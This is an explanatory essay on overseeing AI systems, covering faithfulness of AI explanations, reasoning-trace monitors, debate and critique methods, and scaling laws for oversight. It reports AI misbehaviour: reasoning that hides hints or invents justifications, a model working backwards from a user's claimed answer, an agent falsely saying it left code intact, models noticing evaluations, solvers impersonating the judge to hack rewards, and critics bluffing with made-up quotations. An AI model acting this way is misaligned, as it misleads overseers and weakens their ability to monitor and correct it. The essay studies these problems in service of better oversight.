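Fok and Weld connect this to psychological research on groups. In some tasks, a single member with the right answer can persuade the others if the answer is what psychologists call demonstrable. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share a language or system of rules and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. An AI might explain its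 answer very well and still fail to demonstrate it to a panel that lacks this knowledge.

Suppose the AI bases its claim that the heart drug is safe on a pattern across 40,000 genetic measurements. It can give the panel every measurement, but the members won't be able to tell whether the pattern is real or what it means for patients. The AI can explain the pattern in words they understand, but they would have to check that explanation against the same data they couldn't interpret. If Fok and Weld are right, such an explanation won't help the panel decide unless the AI can reduce the pattern to something the members can test, such as a prediction about patients whose records they already have.

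Evidence that people can read may also mislead them if the AI selects it. The AI systems in these fact-checking studies had not learned to choose quotations or links that would win approval. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human approval learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. Readers who opened the source would catch an invented quotation but not a selective one.

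An explanation can still help someone who can't verify the answer if it reveals an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning. Fok and Weld describe an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has reason to distrust the diagnosis without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI often has credible reasons for its mistakes, and a diagnosis may be right even when the reason for it is bad. The highlight is also a useful warning only if the AI actually based its diagnosis on that mark.

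## Do AI explanations report what produced the answer, and must they?

An overseer can sometimes rely on an explanation that misreports how the AI reached its answer. Suppose an AI says that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, and the product is the same whether the AI searched for the factors, remembered them or guessed. When people can check every premise and step, as they can in a proof, a valid explanation is enough even if it is unfaithful.

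Other answers rest on a weighing that nobody can check in this way. Suppose the AI recommends approving the heart drug because it prevents heart attacks in younger patients, and says that this benefit outweighs a slightly higher risk of stroke in older ones. The medicines panel can confirm both effects in the trial records, but it can't confirm that the AI gave each the right weight. For that, it has to rely on the explanation as a court relies on an expert witness's testimony, which is no longer good evidence if the witness formed the opinion in some other way. The panel would be trusting a weighing that never happened if the AI had actually relied on the manufacturer's name.

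Faithful testimony could help the panel even if its members never learned to weigh the evidence themselves. Suppose the AI recommends 100 drugs and says each time that it weighed the trial evidence. It did so for 70 of them, and 90% of those are safe. For the other 30 it went by the manufacturer's name, and only 60% of those are safe. The panel can't tell the 81 safe drugs from the 19 dangerous ones because every explanation reads the same.

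If the AI disclosed when it had relied on the company's name, the panel could approve the 70 drugs and send back the 30. It would approve 63 of the 81 safe drugs (78%) and 7 of the 19 dangerous ones (37%), a discrimination of 41 points. This works only if the panel recognises that a company's name is a poor reason. Seven dangerous drugs would still reach the market, because the AI can weigh the evidence badly even when it faithfully reports how it did so.

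Most explanations of hard judgments contain both reasoning the panel can check and claims it has to treat as testimony. The panel may be able to follow eighty pages of dosage modelling, for example, but have to take the AI's word that liver damage seen in rats is unlikely to occur in people. Omissions cause a similar problem. If the AI noticed two patients with liver damage and dismissed them as irrelevant, a faithful account of how it reached its answer would include them, and the panel could object. A valid argument about the drug's concentration in the blood might leave them out.

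Overseers also need to know what produced a system's answers when they are deciding whether to keep using it. If an AI judged a drug safe because of the manufacturer's name and constructed a proof afterwards, the proof could be sound and still give overseers little reason to trust the AI's answer about the next drug. With a faithful account of how the AI chose its answer, overseers could predict what would happen when the name changes and test that prediction.

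### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people explaining their choices often cannot directly observe the cause and instead name one that seems plausible. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

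It may be fair to demand more of AI systems than of human experts, because institutions don't depend heavily on experts' insight into their own minds. Regulators ask panel members to declare payments from drug companies, since asking whether a payment influenced someone's vote would be of little use. Regulators also know roughly what tends to bias people. Overseers know much less about what might bias an AI system, and it could be something as odd as an answer's position in a list.

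### The hint test

Nobody can look at a trace and see whether it is faithful, so researchers create cases where they know at least one cause of the answer:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model now switches to C, the cue probably caused the change.
4. They read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the cue.

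If 80 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the cue in 20 of those cases, the score is 25%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some answers would have switched without the cue. Careful versions of the test correct for this.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid gives the example of a question about Australia's capital, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B. A model that has picked up the pattern might answer Sydney and explain that Sydney is the country's best-known city, without mentioning the pattern.

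Cues of this kind lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out their reasoning because the researchers asked them to. Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, which might have made the written reasoning a better record of what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

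In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do this on almost every question but rarely wrote that it was following a hint. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the models often made up justifications for the wrong answer instead. The reward depended only on the answer, so unfaithful reasoning can develop even when nobody rewards convincing text.

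These percentages cover only questions where a planted cue changed the answer, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of everything Claude wrote was unfaithful. The test also can't detect causes that the researchers didn't plant. The scores are for models from early 2025. TecnoAndroid and Exame were still citing them in late 2026, but by then developers had released much more capable models, which could score higher or lower.

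### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests show that something is missing from an explanation, but not what happened inside the model. To investigate this, researchers use circuit tracing. They build a simplified copy of the model whose internal parts correspond to recognisable features, such as "a number ending in 6", and follow how these features influence one another and the answer. They then alter some of the features in the original model to see whether the output changes as predicted.

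Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other worked out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The explanation is valid, and anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model presumably learned to add by training on many sums, and learned to describe addition from texts that people wrote. Nothing in ordinary training forces its description of addition to match how it adds.

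The unfaithful explanation does no harm here, since the reader can check it. In a more troubling example from the same research, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4, and the tracing indicated that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

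The true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, so the correct result is 3. A user could find the mistake with a calculator, even without knowing where the 0.8 came from. Otherwise, they would think the model had independently confirmed their answer, when it had only repeated that answer and added some working.

The method relies on a simplified copy that doesn't capture everything the model does, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So a medicines panel could not yet get a complete trace of how an AI had weighed thousands of papers.

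The explanation of 36 + 59 also came after the answer, whereas a reasoning trace comes before it and can help produce it. TecnoAndroid describes a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University. Someone is solving a problem at a blackboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, and can write one word before each loss. When they start again, they see only the problem and the words so far. The words help them reach the solution but don't record the thinking they did in each ten-second interval. On this view, a model uses its trace as notes to itself. The model may need those notes to reach its answer, but a reader may still misunderstand how the model used them.

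### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

In July 2026, at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava presented an objection to hint tests. According to Exame, they showed that a hint can influence the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it. Suppose a professor's note leads a model to examine option C first. The model finds two real arguments for C, writes them down and chooses C because of them. The trace omits the note that led the model to begin with C, so the hint test counts it as unfaithful, although the arguments in it did lead to the answer.

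Researchers can also test faithfulness in other ways, such as replacing part of the written reasoning. If the answer changes, that suggests the model was using that part. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. If half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's omissions also counted as faithful, its score would rise from 25% to about 63%. This is only an illustration, since the proportion varied between models.

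The objection is right that a "faithful" explanation should not have to list every influence on an answer. No readable text could do so, because a model performs an enormous number of calculations for each word. Omitting a cause is also different from inventing a reason that played no part, and a score that combines the two does not show how often each occurs.

It is less reassuring for an overseer who depends on testimony. Suppose a client tells an expert witness in advance which conclusion they want, and the expert then finds real arguments for it and is persuaded by them. A court would still want to know about the request, because it explains why the expert looked for those arguments and perhaps not for opposing ones. Likewise, a panel that can check the two arguments for C loses little when the trace omits the professor's note, but a panel that has to trust the AI's overall weighing loses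 the one fact that would have made it suspicious. For oversight, the omissions to count are those that would have changed the overseer's decision, and neither kind of test measures them directly.

### AI overseers that read the reasoning

People can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically use one AI to review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

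A record of an agent's actions can show whether it did what it says it did, but not why. TecnoAndroid describes an OpenAI report about an incident on 6 October 2026, in which an agent removed a component from some code and then stated that it had left the component intact. Anyone with a record of the changes could refute that statement. To learn why the agent removed the component, a monitor would have to interpret what the agent wrote.

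Seeing a model's reasoning seems to have made a monitor worse at catching the model's violations in a security simulation that AISI ran. According to Exame, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame adds that OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, doesn't give the number of records AISI compared or a reason the monitor did worse.

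Exame doesn't report how often the monitor flagged harmless records, so it's unclear whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from harmless records or only more lenient. Suppose it wrongly flagged 30% of harmless records when it saw only the actions. If it still flagged 30% when it also saw the reasoning, its sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. If it flagged only about 8%, its sensitivity stayed the same and it just became more lenient. A developer could correct leniency by lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging, but that wouldn't restore lost sensitivity.

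Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse in 4,551 judgments of restaurant recommendations, where elaborate traces led to more false rejections instead of more missed errors. The table's figures for that study compare no trace with a detailed one, in the half of the experiment where reviews were not labeled with the restaurant they described.

| | AISI's test | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
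| Overseer | GPT-6.2 Astra | Five models from four developers |
| Work under review | GPT-6 Astra's actions in a security simulation | Restaurant recommendations |
| Reasoning shown | The agent's own, in full | Claims of careful checking, written from templates |
| Errors missed | Rose from 19% to 51% | Fell from 1.4% to 0% |
| Correct work rejected | — | Rose from 39% to 60% |

For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, these overseers missed about 7 fewer errors when they saw the detailed trace, but they also rejected 105 more correct recommendations. Showing the trace would be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. A medicines panel might accept that ratio, but a company that uses AI overseers to save its staff time probably wouldn't.

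The missing labels were part of the problem. About 60% of the false rejections in that half of the experiment included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding labels eliminated this complaint and reduced false rejections. With the most elaborate trace, the most susceptible overseer, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rejected 96% of correct recommendations without labels and 65% with them.

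But even with labels, three of the five overseers rejected more correct work as the traces became more detailed. Some of their stated reasons suggest that this happened because detailed traces contained more claims of checking that the overseers could find unproven. For example, if a trace claimed that the assistant had confirmed good service but no review mentioned the service, the overseer rejected the recommendation. The overseers' confidence also did not always help identify their errors. The Alibaba model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

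### Why the two results may differ

The most important difference is probably how easy the errors were to recognise. Chen and colleagues always showed overseers a review that revealed the problem, so the overseers missed almost no errors, and the trace could affect only how they treated correct work. In AISI's test, the monitor missed about a fifth of the violations even before it saw any reasoning. When an action is hard to classify, the agent's account can make it seem reasonable. Chen and colleagues say their study leaves open whether a trace can hide an error that is hard to find.

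The reasoning also differed. The templates asserted that the assistant had checked each requirement, in the same words for all five overseers. An agent's own reasoning is more likely to contain reasons for its next action. An overseer can check "I confirmed that the restaurant is cheap" against the reviews, whereas "this step is needed to finish the task" can encourage it to see the action from the agent's side. The instructions may also have mattered, since Chen and colleagues told their overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

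The monitor in AISI's test also came from the same family as the agent. According to Exame, AISI warns that related models may share blind spots, so the monitor might easily accept the same reasoning the agent did. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The test therefore can't show whether another developer's model would have missed fewer violations.

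These explanations are guesses until someone varies one factor at a time. One experiment would hide the revealing review in the restaurant task among hundreds of others, so that overseers without a trace missed about a fifth of the errors. If overseers with detailed traces then missed more, how easily the evidence can be seen would explain much of the difference.

Reading the reasoning can also help. Exame mentions tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors had missed when they saw only the actions. An agent may write down a plan that its individual actions don't reveal. Developers could try to keep this benefit by running two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and investigating whenever either raises an alarm. On AISI's figures, the pair would miss at most 19% of violations,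 because a violation would have to get past both monitors. If the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss about 10%, but two copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes. Using two monitors would also produce more false alarms.

This benefit may shrink as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's summary of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in monitorability on some tests. AISI also says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI bases its finding about GPT-6 Astra largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

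Tests of monitoring may not show what happens in ordinary use, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for statements that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, such statements appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions OpenAI examined from Codex, its programming agent. These figures count only what the models wrote in their reasoning, which may be incomplete.

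## Does an opponent who attacks the explanation make judges more accurate?

An AI that explains its own answer also chooses what the overseer sees. Suppose again that two of the 6,000 patients in the heart drug's trials developed liver damage and the AI's summary leaves them out. The medicines panel would have to read most of the records to be fairly sure of finding even one of them. A second AI with the same records, rewarded whenever the panel refused the drug, would look for those patients. The panel would then only have to check two records.

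But the second AI would earn the same reward if the drug were safe, so the reward would also encourage it to attack a sound explanation. An opponent helps only if the panel can tell its good objections from its bad ones.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In its basic form it has five steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive the same question, and each commits to an answer.
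2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.
5. Developers repeat this many times, often with one model playing both sides, so that the model learns to win.

If an AI claims that no patient was harmed, its opponent can win by identifying a patient who was. Training should therefore teach both systems to avoid claims that the other could refute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) says this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

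Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question that AI. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time, which imitates the bad case of an AI that defends whatever it has said, true or not. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, and discrimination is twice the accuracy minus 100 points. The same conversion works for debate if we treat either debater's answer as the one under review.

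### When only the debaters can read the text

Michael and colleagues had people, most of them from New York University's debating team, debate in place of future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or gave up a little of their score to hear more.

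Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, so discrimination was 68 points with an opponent and 48 without one. Debates were also about a third shorter. When the researchers reviewed the mistakes, they found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the debate mistakes, and that the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of the consultancy mistakes. More skilful debaters should make fewer such omissions, while more skilful consultants should mislead judges more often.

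When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter. They also added consultancy several months into the project, so the two conditions did not fully overlap in time.

Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Critics of explanations expect the opposite from a single persuasive AI. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) also covered tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. On those tasks, debate did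 not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this pattern to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Finding evidence would still help a medicines panel that has the trial records but no time to read them. It would help less with a pattern in 40,000 genetic measurements, which the members couldn't interpret even if a debater pointed to it.

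### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test with human judges. Its five experiments involved 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges were at a disadvantage because they knew less than the debater, not because a text was hidden from them.

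Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted these beliefs. Here, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research. Next, they either read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, or questioned a single consultant for three rounds. They then answered again. Each person judged only one case.

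| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | Rose from 57 to 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | Rose from 58 to 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | — | — | Rose from 53 to 57 |

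Debate improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Consultancy made them much more confident but no more accurate, which is a bad combination for an overseer.

The debate group had more room to improve than the consultancy group, but this explains only a small part of its gain. Most of the group started with the wrong answer, so even random changes of mind would have moved it towards 50%. In fact, 23 people switched, for a net gain of 15 people with the right answer. Had they switched regardless of whether they were right, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, a net gain of about four.

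The starting position was partly a product of the design, because Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to hold the correct general belief. This let them test whether debate misled people as well as whether it corrected them. When one side was too large, they removed some of its responses at random. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among people who began with the correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those who began with the false one. The second gain was much larger, but most people in that group were still wrong.

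A final accuracy of 57.6% is a discrimination of only 15 points. With 92 people, that isn't reliably better than chance or than the consultancy group's final score. The evidence is firmer if we include two more of the experiments, in which people read a debate and answered again before discussing it in a group. Across all three, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final figure is clearly above chance, but a medicines panel with that accuracy would still be wrong about four drugs in ten.

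Carro and colleagues' results are compatible with the benefit carrying over fully to related questions or not at all. The researchers suggest that it did carry over, because people scored about as well on related questions as on the question debated. But the score on related questions was not significantly above chance, and the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 14 points either way.

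The experiment may also have made true claims easier to defend. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with the general belief behind its claim. In the aircraft example, the debater with the false claim had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent could cite Concorde. A false claim about a new drug might not contradict anything the panel has heard of. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

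Combining several people's judgments raised accuracy further. The researchers sorted 216 of the participants into groups of three who had read the same debate and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident answers. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the experiment where people discussed the debate with one another, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence was somewhat informative after a debate, since people who put theirs at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time. These results suggest having the panel vote before any discussion, with members recording how sure they are.

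### When judges have already seen the AI's answer

The judges in these experiments did not know which side the AI would have favoured. Real overseers usually will know, and they will often have good reason to think the AI is right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple kinds of help for judges in that position, using two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

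In their first experiment, 192 people discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them also saw short arguments for both answers, a minimal form of debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only talked to it 69%, and people who also saw the arguments 73%. So neither group did better than they would have by copying the model's answers. Jain and colleagues similarly found no clear benefit from showing fact-checkers a case for each verdict.

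The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This group was right 73% of the time, the other group 74%, and GPT-4 75%.

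Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. That is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to expose a mistake, and experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a layperson find the right answer. Even so, participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

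Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But on the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

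Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers, and a model gets 25 of those 40 right and 45 of the other 60. The model scores 70, but the person scores 85 by answering those 40 themselves and copying the model on the rest. A better model that gets all 40 right and 55 of the others scores 95, and the person would catch none of its five mistakes. The message counts don't prove that this happened, since harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more errors. On the other task in the 2022 experiment, which involved long stories that nobody had time to finish, the number of messages made no difference.

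According to Recchia and colleagues, no published experiment with human judges has shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with a leading model. In open consultancy, the AI argues for its own best answer, so judges who always agree with it are as accurate as it is. This standard is hard to beat, and it is partly the wrong one for a medicines panel, because accuracy alone doesn't measure oversight. Still, if no method has beaten it, the advantage over ordinary consultancy that Michael and colleagues found might not appear with an AI that is usually right.

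### When AI systems are the judges

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, using AI judges. In their debates, a strong model answers a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. The judge can see the whole problem, and neither copy of the strong model has to defend an answer it has assessed as wrong.

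The results are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which give equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
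| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The extra computing power doesn't seem to explain this, because on the programming tasks a second consultant didn't have the same effect as a critic. The size of the gain depends on the instructions. For the larger Qwen pair, it was 7.3 points with simpler instructions instead of 14.0.

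Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, the study can't show which matters more. A developer could test both conditions before relying on debate, at least on problems with known answers.

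A medicines panel would easily meet the first condition, since the critic would know far more than its members, but the second would be harder to meet. If the critic says that the dosage model uses the wrong rate for how fast the liver breaks down the drug, and the members can't check that, they have only one expert's word against another's.

Carro and colleagues repeated their science debates with AI judges and got mixed results. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, but Google's small Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates the contrast. Its AI judges were "weaker" than the debater,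 but most of them answered these questions much better than the human participants did, both before and after the debate.

### One critique instead of a whole debate

A full debate may not be necessary. In the three pairs that had benefited from debate, a single critique produced almost all of the benefit, since 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same when Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the opening statements.

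This fits earlier research on critiques, which are AI-written statements of what is wrong with an answer. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found the same for program code. In both studies, the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether the critic or the answer writer gains the advantage as models improve.

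False alarms can do a lot of harm when most answers are right. Suppose the AI declares 100 drugs safe and 80 of them are. A critic convinces the panel to refuse 14 of the 20 dangerous drugs (70%) and 24 of the 80 safe ones (30%). Discrimination, the gap between those two rates, is a respectable 40 points, but 24 of the panel's 38 refusals are mistakes. If approving a dangerous drug is more than about 1.7 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the panel is still better off than if it had approved everything.

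The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers rather than objecting to correct ones. They were free to agree and had not been trained to win. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer has an incentive to object even when the answer is correct.

### Training with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did train a model for that reward, using Gemini and competition-style mathematics problems. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training, decided whether each solution was right without access to the correct answers.

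In one version, the solver worked alone, and its reward rose with how often the judge accepted its solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the share of problems it got right began to fall, much as skeptics of explanations would predict. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

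With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher with the critic (74.7% versus 72.6%). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with the critic stable, and only half of the training examples in that version taught the model to solve problems.

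The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but by the end of training these critics behaved just like the ones told to attack, and both kinds rarely conceded.

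When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model that misleads because it was told to may be easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead without being told to.

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics now bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming the solver had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, but their critics had not been trained to win. Replies probably matter more once the critic has learned to bluff.

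Even the normal judge was not far behind the solver, getting about 67% of the problems right on its own. The medicines panel can't work out the answers itself, and the effect of training a critic against judges who are that far behind the solver is unknown.

### How far can the judge fall behind?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had many language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other to maintain it. In the debate game, two copies of a model argued for opposing answers over three rounds and another model judged. The researchers rated each model in each role, using the Elo system from chess, and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website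 where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

If a model with rating E_G oversees one with rating E_H in a given game, the chance that it succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues used trends in players' ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. They estimated 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved finding hidden flaws in code, identifying a secret opponent and stopping a simulated escape. On this rating scale, a player has a 50% chance of beating an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher.

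Debate has by far the highest success rate of the four games, but a judge who tosses a coin would win half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is a discrimination of about 3 points, so the judge learns almost nothing from the debate at that gap.

The trends within the game are more encouraging. On three of the four sets of questions, judges became more accurate as their general capability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither side's capability made much difference. These results also suggest that better debaters won't help much by themselves, contrary to what Michael and colleagues expected from their human debaters. However, the models were from 2025 or earlier and had not been trained to debate.

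If the judge's ability is what matters, one option is to use a stronger judge. Engels and colleagues consider a chain of models in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each work 90% of the time, all three work only 73% of the time. A medicines panel that handed its vote to such a chain would directly oversee only the first model.

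## What if nobody can find the flaw in a long argument?

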